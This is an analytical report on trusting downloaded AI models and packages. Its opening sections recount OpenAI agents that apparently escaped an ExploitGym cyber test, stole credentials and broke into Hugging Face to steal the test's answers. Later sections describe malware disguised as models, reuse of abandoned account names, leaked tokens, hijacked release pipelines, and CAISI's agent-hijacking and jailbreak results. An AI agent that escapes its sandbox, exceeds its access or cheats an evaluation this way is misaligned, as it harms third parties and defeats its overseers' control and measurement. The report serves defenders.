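OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and cut off their direct access to the internet. The models ran as agents, meaning they could run programs and act on the results. They escaped through a flaw in the software that supplied them with packages.

The agents seem to have inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

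The agents got in through flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They then collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and used them to reach other internal systems. The technical report from OpenAI lists the main results:

- The agents ran programs on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one machine.
- They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.
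- They took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Someone closed the request and deleted the change before it reached any release.

In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the Hugging Face break-in as a "platform-level compromise", whereas on other services its models had accessed individual accounts.

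Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. On OpenAI's own network, the agents also placed their software on a storage server under the name of a trusted package, so any machine requesting that package could have received theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any machine had run the substitute. An intruder on a hub could replace a model in the same way, and a user who checked a pinned hash or the producer's signature would detect the change.

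### Reconciling the dates

Published dates for the break-in differ by several days, mostly because they refer to different events. The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July and include the agents' preparations on other companies' services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) also dates the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July.

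These two accounts agree. The company estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, according to a line quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Counting back that long from the last recovered action puts their entry in the early hours of 11 July.

OpenAI begins its account of the break-in on 8 July, when agents taking its cyber tests reached the public internet. Time zones may explain part of the difference between this date and 9 July, since 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California. Agents in other OpenAI training runs had already reached the public internet in May.

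News reports give different dates too. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* places the attack on the weekend of 11 July, which fits. The Stack places it early in the following week, probably because Hugging Face wrote in its first announcement, on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week.

The risk to people who downloaded models began before 11 July. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. From that day, the agents could have changed those users' models without breaking into Hugging Face. Anyone else who had found the credentials earlier could have done the same.

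The end of the period is also uncertain. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. A cautious defender would therefore check downloads made from 10 to 20 July.

### "No evidence of tampering"

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that users run on the hub). It used different wording for its software supply chain, which it said "was verified clean". That supply chain consists of its published packages and its container images, which are bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run.

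The second phrase is stronger. To verify that a package is clean, a company can compare it with a copy known to be good or rebuild it from trusted source code. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure which method it used. It did say that, in its wider investigation, it ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions to work out what they had done and which credentials they had touched, and that it brought in outside specialists.

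A search of that kind can find tampering, but it cannot easily show that none occurred. If an investigation would catch a share *d* of all alterations and would never mistake a sound model for an altered one, then finding nothing favors the model being unaltered by a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − d). As an invented example, take a 1% chance of alteration before the investigation. If d = 90%, the ratio is 10, and finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If d = 50%, the ratio is 2, and the chance falls only to about 0.5%. It reaches zero only if the investigation would catch every alteration.

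Some accounts of the statement dropped this distinction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reported Hugging Face as saying that nobody had tampered with any public models, datasets or Spaces. SC Media kept the original meaning.

Hugging Face's own wording also became firmer. In its 27 July timeline, the company wrote that, apart from the five datasets, "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". Eleven more days of investigation may well have justified more confidence, but the reconstruction covers only the roughly 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover", and there may have been others. Dubach similarly notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorised package releases does not mean that the agents were unable to change a package.

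OpenAI's report describes agents reusing a public dataset repository on Hugging Face to store private data they had taken. OpenAI does not identify the repository's owner in that passage. Hugging Face could reasonably leave the repository out of a statement about tampering if the agents had created it, but the statement would need an exception if it belonged to an unsuspecting user.

Sabotage of models is less likely because the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a test, and altering a stranger's language model would not have helped them do that. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the effect.

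This evidence concerns only the agents. They used a dataset that was public at the time to send commands and collect results, and those results included temporary credentials for Hugging Face's machines. A stranger who found the credentials before they expired might have used them for another purpose. There is no sign that this happened, but it would not appear in the log of the agents' actions. It might appear in Hugging Face's access logs.

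### Checking a model downloaded that week

A hypothetical firm downloaded a language model from Hugging Face on Sunday 12 July. The laboratory that made it had released it in June.

The firm's best evidence would be a hash that somebody recorded outside Hugging Face before 10 July. It could come from the laboratory's website, the firm's backups or another company that downloaded the same version in June. If the hash matches, the firm has the same files that were available before the break-in, and it no longer matters how thorough Hugging Face's investigation was. A hash that the firm copied from the hub on 12 July would be much weaker evidence, since an intruder could have changed it along with the files.

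The laboratory's signature would be about as good, provided that the firm knew which identity to expect and the laboratory had signed with a key or login outside Hugging Face's control. It would also work for a model that first appeared during the break-in, when no earlier hash could exist. But an intruder could replace the model with an older version that the laboratory had also signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, so the firm should also check the version.

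With neither, the firm has to rely on Hugging Face's findings. Downloading the model again and comparing the copies would help only a little. A difference would be worth investigating, but matching copies could both have been altered. The firm would do better to look for someone with an older copy to compare against.

In capability terms, the firm may assume the following about an intruder on the hub:

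| What the firm has | Intruder's power over the downloaded files |
|---|---|
| A matching hash recorded outside the hub before 10 July | No changes after the recording |
| A valid signature from the expected producer, made with a key or login that the hub does not control | No changes after the signing, but the intruder could have substituted an older signed version |
| A valid signature that depends only on the producer's account at the hub | Make Arbitrary Changes, unless the producer has checked the transparency log for signings it did not make |
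| None of these | Make Arbitrary Changes |

In the last case, Hugging Face's findings make an alteration unlikely, and a firm with little at stake could reasonably remove the capability from its list. A hospital should probably keep it there until it finds a matching hash from an independent source, though even that would not reduce the laboratory's own power over the model.

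## The fake OpenAI model and other misuse of trusted names

Attackers can reach a hub's users without breaking into the hub. In May 2026, somebody uploaded malware disguised as an OpenAI model to Hugging Face, and within a day it topped the hub's list of trending models. OpenAI's good reputation did not protect anyone who downloaded the malware, because it did not come from OpenAI.

A reputation belongs to a person or an organisation, but a user sees only a name on a page. The name is tied to an account that can upload files, and often to an automated process that builds and publishes each release. Attackers have misused names, accounts and release processes, and in one case an attacker spent years earning a reputation of their own.

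### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its genuine address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and analysed it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

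The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, and kept its link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was in the instructions, where they told users to download the repository and run a script.

The script first printed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. It then used a function whose name suggested that it was verifying a checksum to fetch a command from a public text-sharing site and run it out of sight. On Windows, this installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

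Using a safe weight format or turning off trust_remote_code would not have protected users, because they ran the script themselves. Pinning would have frozen the script's contents but not the command it fetched, which the attackers could change without touching the repository.

Checking the account would have exposed the fake. A user who followed the link to the model from OpenAI's website would have arrived at the openai account. A link from the model's page to OpenAI would not have been evidence, since anyone can add one. The repository's recent creation was also a warning, but a weak one, because the genuine model was only a few weeks old.

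### How the attackers got to the top of the list

The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and bases this mainly on the names of the accounts that liked it:

| Pattern of the account name | Number of accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
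| Anything else | 10 |

Real people sometimes choose names like these, but it is unlikely that 98.5% of genuine users would have names that fit two templates. Some of the accounts also followed a user called anthfu. On 24 April, anthfu had uploaded six repositories named as if they were versions of popular models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address.

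The evidence about downloads is less direct. The total works out at about 226 downloads a minute and one like for every 366 downloads, and a program can download the same files repeatedly. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the script.

The attacker apparently needed only to copy a page and control a few hundred accounts to fake OpenAI's description and a large following. Trending lists are especially easy to exploit because they favour recent activity, so they can promote a repository before anyone has had time to examine it.

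It is unclear who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) connects the attack with ValleyRAT, malware that it attributes exclusively to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that this campaign and an earlier one are "possibly linked" because they shared a server.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News mentions any change to how the hub counts downloads or ranks trending models, so those figures may still be as easy to fake as before.

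### Names that their owners gave up

An attacker can sometimes register the exact name of a trusted producer. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns that malicious users register organisation names similar or identical to those of known organisations. An identical name is available if the real organisation never opened an account or closed the one it had.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes how attackers can reuse the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. Programs usually request a model by its author and title, such as DentalAI/toothfAIry in the paper's fictional example. When DentalAI deletes its account, Hugging Face makes the name available again. An attacker can register it, upload a different model under the old title, and wait for programs to download it.

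Users may get no warning that a model has been replaced. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that need the model stop working until the attacker recreates it. But if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before the old one is deleted, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. Once the attacker registers the old name, their model replaces the redirect without interruption.

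Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models straight from Hugging Face and puts a green tick next to those that Google has verified. Some models with ticks came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the model's environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

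The tick meant that Google had confirmed the model would run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily think Google had judged it safe. Registering an abandoned name therefore let the attacker benefit from Google's reputation as well as the original author's.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Some of these references were in default settings or example notebooks, where a developer might not think to look.

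Pinning the model to a particular commit (a saved version that the hub identifies by a hash) would have stopped the attack. A program that requests a commit missing from the attacker's repository gets an error instead of the attacker's model. If the attacker copies the old repository to make that commit available, the program gets the original files. Checking when the current owner registered the account could also reveal the switch, even though the account name stayed the same.

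After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. If the scan only looks for missing authors, it could still miss an attacker who registers a name between two scans. Saraf and Balassiano also told Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. They recommend that organisations check important models and then keep their own copies, so that their systems no longer depend on the name.

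### Leaked tokens for genuine accounts

An access token is a string of characters that lets a program act on behalf of a user. Developers sometimes publish code with tokens still in it. In November 2023, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings that looked like Hugging Face tokens, then checked which of them still worked by querying the hub.

Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported 1,681 valid tokens that gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and VMware. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write access, and 77 of these gave write access to an organisation's account.

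Lanyado had write access to the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, three well-known families of language models. He showed this by creating a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. He could also have altered 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

A user who checked the account's name and age would have found nothing wrong, because the account belonged to Meta. Faking Meta's approval would have taken only a search of public code. If Meta had signed its files with a key that the token did not unlock, checking the signature would have exposed a replaced file. Pinning would have protected users who had already chosen a good version, but not those who arrived after the change.

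Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Lasso also found that an older type of token, which Hugging Face had declared obsolete, could still download private models. Hugging Face fixed this after the report. But leaks have continued, as the July 2026 break-in showed.

### Official releases with malware inside

Sometimes the malicious file is an official release. Ultralytics, a company known for its image-recognition models, distributes its software through PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of it there. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* notes that the first alarm was about ComfyUI, a package that depends on Ultralytics's software.

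Ultralytics used a service called Trusted Publishing. When the project's automated workflow on GitHub builds a release, it gets a short-lived credential for uploading to PyPI, and it attaches an attestation that shows which workflow published the package. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attackers published in two rounds:

| | How the attackers published | Attestation |
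|---|---|---|
| First round | They tampered with stored files that the real workflow used to build the package | Valid |
| Second round | They used an old PyPI token that nobody had cancelled | None |

The head of Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. According to Socket, a software security company, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the signing system, rejected this and pointed to the valid attestations. Woodruff was right about the mechanism, because the attestation correctly identified the workflow that had built the malicious package.

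A tool that required an attestation would have blocked only the second round. Someone could have caught the first by comparing the package with the project's public source code, since the attackers had added their program during the build.

The LiteLLM library had two similar failures in 2026. In the first, attackers used a stolen token to upload two credential-stealing versions on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the token's theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own software.

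Accounts of the first attack differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI runs the service and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, which would total only 68,000 in 40 minutes but about 258,000 over PyPI's longer period. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of all installations simply took the newest version.

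The attack did not affect LiteLLM's own ready-made package for running its server, because that package used pinned versions. Requiring an attestation would have been less useful, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so users had no reason to expect one.

PyPI also recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have excluded the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of another package, telnyx, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else discovers the problem before the cooldown ends. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, but if every user waited three days, detection would depend more on the specialists who scan new packages.

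After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline and began signing its server packages. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, so this time checking the signature would not have protected users. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys, but a hijacked pipeline could presumably still obtain one and sign with it.

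AI laboratories face the same risk. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, Mistral AI's package for connecting to its models, in a campaign that also hit more than 170 other packages. A developer who chose Mistral for its reputation and used its official package could still have installed malware.

### XZ Utils and a reputation earned over years

The attacker in the XZ Utils case earned trust through his own contributions instead of stealing someone else's name. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021, a volunteer who called himself Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. He gradually gained the trust of the project's overworked maintainer and the right to publish releases. In February 2024, he released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its author access to computers running that version.

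Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took around half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version.

Other developers relied on the attacker's more than two years of genuine work, which is hard to fake. An attacker who can wait that long probably has a salary or a sponsor. He would have passed checks on identity, signatures and account age, because his account was old and he had the right to sign releases. Wiz compares him to an insider because he already had permission to change the code. A three-day cooldown would also have expired long before Freund noticed the delay.

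Comparing the published release with the source code in the public repository could have exposed the backdoor, because the release contained a build instruction missing from the repository. The rest of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data. For this reason, PyPI advises projects not to accept files that reviewers cannot read.

Model producers cannot follow that advice, because a model's weights are unreadable by nature. A trusted contributor to an open model could submit altered weights, and the project's other members would have no source code to compare them with. They could only test the model or check how the contributor had trained it.

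### Whether a good reputation predicts safety

A well-known producer has more to lose, probably has better security, and may respond faster when something goes wrong. After the March attack, for example, LiteLLM brought in Google's Mandiant security team and compared dozens of earlier releases with the source code. Meta and other organisations also responded quickly, cancelling their leaked tokens within a day.

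Some evidence suggests that established projects are safer than new ones. PyPI reports that most malware there arrives in new packages, often with names that imitate existing ones. Attacks on established projects seem to be less common, but they reach far more people. PyPI does not publish what share of new packages, or of old ones, turn out to be malicious, so defenders cannot use this evidence to estimate the risk of either.

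The incidents cannot supply one either, because they were all failures. They show that reputable producers can be compromised, but not whether they are compromised less often than other producers. Lanyado's search came closer to a survey and included some of the best-known companies, but he did not report how many organisations had leaked nothing, or compare large ones with small ones.

A proper test would score each producer on information available in advance, such as the age of its account, its record of releases and whether it signs them. Researchers would then compare how often producers with high and low scores were later compromised. Even so, the results could mislead. Attackers prefer popular targets, which could make reputable producers look less secure than they are. Specialists also examine popular projects more closely, so they probably miss more compromises in obscure ones. And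 the score would not have exposed Jia Tan, who had a good record before his attack.

Even a perfect score for the producer would be of little use if the file came from someone else. Let *q* be the chance that a file really comes from the producer it names, and *r* the chance that a genuine file from that producer is compromised. If impostors' files are always malicious, then:

chance of a malicious or compromised file = (1 − q) + q × r

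Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| | q | r | Chance of a bad file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good producer, with a quick look at the name | 99% | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| A producer ten times as safe, with the same quick look | 99% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| The original producer, with a careful identity check | 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Checking that the first producer really made the file cuts the risk by about 90%, whereas switching to the safer producer barely reduces it. A famous producer may have a lower *q* than an obscure one, because impostors have more reason to impersonate it. Once the defender has established who made the file, most of the remaining risk depends on the producer's own security, and reputation becomes useful evidence.

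### What a defender may assume about impostors and intruders

For a model or package that carries a reputable producer's name, the assumptions depend on what the defender has checked:

| What the defender has checked | What an adversary could still have done |
|---|---|
| The description, download count or trending rank | Make Arbitrary Changes |
| The account is the one that the producer's own website links to | Make Arbitrary Changes, if they hold a leaked token or have claimed a name that the producer gave up |
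| The files match a version pinned by hash | No changes after the pinning, except to anything the files fetch when they run |
| The producer's expected signature is valid, and the hub does not control the key | No changes after the signing, but Make Arbitrary Changes before it if they controlled the release process |
| The package also matches public source code that outsiders have reviewed | Make Limited Changes, because they would have to hide them from the reviewers |

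The last check is available for software such as LiteLLM, but not for weights. A firm that downloads a signed model from a reputable laboratory can therefore rule out impostors and intruders who took over only the laboratory's account on the hub. It can cite the laboratory's reputation as a reason to think that intruders did not reach the release process, but it should record this as a judgement about the laboratory's security, because the signature does not prove it.

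## DeepSeek, a known producer whose intentions are disputed

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that became famous in January 2025 when it released the weights of its DeepSeek-R1 model. A user who downloads R1 from DeepSeek's account and checks the hash against an independent copy can rule out impostors and intruders on the hub, but still has to decide whether to trust DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's reputation involves three separate questions: whether it can keep intruders out of its systems, whether it is honest about how it makes its models, and whether it would harm its users, by choice or on the Chinese government's orders.

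### Competence and honesty

DeepSeek's record on security is poor. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* lists vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app and a database it left exposed in January 2025. These are bad signs for anyone who sends DeepSeek data. They are weaker evidence about the model weights, because a company may guard its training machines better than its app, but they make it harder to assume that no intruder reached those machines.

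The evidence on DeepSeek's honesty is mixed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the company's V4 Pro model in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the gap at about eight months, based on benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance. But CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which suggests that DeepSeek picked flattering tests rather than inventing results.

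Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) reports a more serious accusation by the US government, that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies systematically steal the capabilities of American models. If DeepSeek secretly trained on another model's answers, its account of the training is incomplete, and its models may have inherited undocumented flaws.

Outsiders cannot easily check how DeepSeek trained its models. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025), by a developer of open models, credits the company with releasing its weights, architecture, training methods and research papers, and claims that anyone could recreate the models from scratch. That list omits the training data, which a verifier would need to replay the training.

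### CAISI's security tests

CAISI's main evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

Two of the tests concerned security. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email. In *jailbreaking*, the user words a request so as to get around the model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

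| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average | Baseline for the comparison |
| Overtly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 responded to 94% | 8% |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline for the comparison |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

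These results do not show malice. Hartford attributes the jailbreaking result to lower spending on safety training, which is plausible. The hijacking result matters whatever the cause, because anyone who can email an agent can add text to its prompt, and with these models that was often enough to take control of the agent.

The political result is a ratio, so it does not show how common such answers were. CAISI later asked a larger set of questions, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that R1-0528's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of party talking points.

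Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He has a point about how the government presented it. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models. Hartford is only partly right that CAISI left out other open models, because it included gpt-oss but not others such as Llama or Mistral.

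He also stresses that CAISI reported no backdoors. However, CAISI's summary describes no test for them, so these results are almost no evidence either way.

CAISI's later work shows how much Chinese models differ. In July 2026, it evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI never hijacked the model, even with the best of 31 public attacks for each scenario, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a browser component. CAISI ran the downloaded weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models on its own servers rather than using the companies' APIs, so the results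 apply to people who run the models themselves. CAISI adds that anyone running the models this way can remove their safeguards.

### CrowdStrike's experiment on political words

CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated whether politically sensitive words make R1 write less secure code. The researchers ran the full model's raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the method:

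1. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security.
2. They prepared 121 versions of a short introduction. The plain version told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".
3. They sent every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts for each model they tested.
4. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and against those scores the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

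With the plain introduction, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model. When the researchers told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the introduction mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned.

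The Tibet example is weaker evidence than it looks. Each introduction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the plain version. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time. With 120 introductions compared against the plain version, chance alone would produce about four such gaps.

The result for each political phrase should be more reliable. CrowdStrike's list of phrases fits a design that combined each one with 12 contexts, which would give 3,000 answers per phrase. But CrowdStrike does not report the rate for each phrase or mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

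The refusals are clearer evidence that DeepSeek's political training affects coding. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 reasons in writing before it answers, and in the refused cases it often planned the program in detail, then gave a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was present, the refusals must have come from the weights.

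CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association might have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect *emergent misalignment*. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which suggests an intention that CrowdStrike did not find.

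### A failed replication

At least one attempt to reproduce the result has failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes work done with a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They tried two of the political triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks, with five answers each. gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference, either with a five-point score like CrowdStrike's or with yes-or-no questions about each vulnerability.

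This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates were 19% and 27%, a comparison with 100 answers on each side would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. The judge in one of these experiments also rated about 85% of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. gersonkroiz acknowledges that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

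Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested whether describing an industry such as healthcare or nuclear power in the prompt changes how secure a model's code is. They found no significant effect across six models. They did not test political words, but their result makes it less likely that just any extra context would have produced CrowdStrike's effect. R1 wrote code for only 43% of their prompts, and their scanners flagged only 1.8% of that code.

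Three studies rated 1.8%, 19% and 85% of R1's code as vulnerable. The choice of tasks and judge evidently affected the result far more than the political words did. The effect CrowdStrike reported may be real, but it needs an independent replication with a larger sample and published data.

This evidence does not support the claim by Senator Cotton's office that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American. CrowdStrike's introductions included "based in the USA" and the names of several American companies, but CrowdStrike reports no such effect.

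### What open weights have let outsiders find

Newer DeepSeek models still avoid criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models with requests about 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these requests, compared with 96% of requests about harmless topics. Moonshot, another Chinese company, blocked 55 of 200 such prompts to its Kimi K3 model before the model could answer. Users who ran the weights themselves would avoid this kind of block, but not behaviour learned in training.

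Open weights also let outside researchers examine and alter a model's internals, which only the developer can do with a closed model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal pattern in R1, and another in Alibaba's Qwen3, that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened each pattern and measured how the models' answers to 30 political questions changed.

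This supports the defenders' claim that anyone can study open weights. But a deliberate backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to find than censorship, which a question about Tiananmen Square easily provokes.

### Restrictions on the service and on the weights

On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published a July order banning DeepSeek from civilian agencies. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the notice, which also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it appears to cover products that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers.

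Other restrictions came earlier. BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block the models in January 2025, that Commerce Department bureaus banned them from government devices that March, and that Congress restricted them in intelligence systems in December. Several US states have bans too. According to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026), Belgium, Italy and Taiwan prohibit government officials from using DeepSeek, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict its use by civil servants.

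DHS's stated reasons mostly concern the hosted service:

| Concern | DeepSeek's app or API | Weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government could read prompts on servers in China | Applies | Does not apply |
| DeepSeek collects account details and may track users | Applies | Does not apply |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
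| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | The user opens no model files | Possible, though a format that stores only weights prevents loading-time code execution |

In the passage that TechRadar quotes, DHS warns of malware in the models and then cites research on the iPhone app, which provides no evidence about the weights. Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks* reports that DHS also told agencies to monitor outgoing network traffic. Monitoring could reveal leaked data but not insecure code that a model had written.

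A few measures target the weights themselves. Consortia that apply to the US government's AI exports programme must exclude open-weight models by Chinese companies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would bar agencies from using models developed in China, Iran, Russia or North Korea without an exemption. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models as of 28 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

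China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology.

### Whether a producer's country is evidence of intent

The best argument for considering jurisdiction is that the Chinese state may be able to override DeepSeek's own intentions. DHS notes that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. The state already influences how models answer through its rules on socialist values, so it could also secretly demand other kinds of training.

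This is a reason to consider sabotage more likely than it would be from an equally competent company that no government could pressure in this way, but it doesn't establish how much more likely. DHS describes a power to access infrastructure, which most directly threatens users' data. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the Chinese government has ordered a company to plant a backdoor in released weights, or that DeepSeek has planted one.

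Jurisdiction also doesn't help a defender distinguish one Chinese model from another, even though CAISI got very different results when it tried to hijack R1-0528 and GLM-5.2. A defender outside the United States might worry about American producers for similar reasons.

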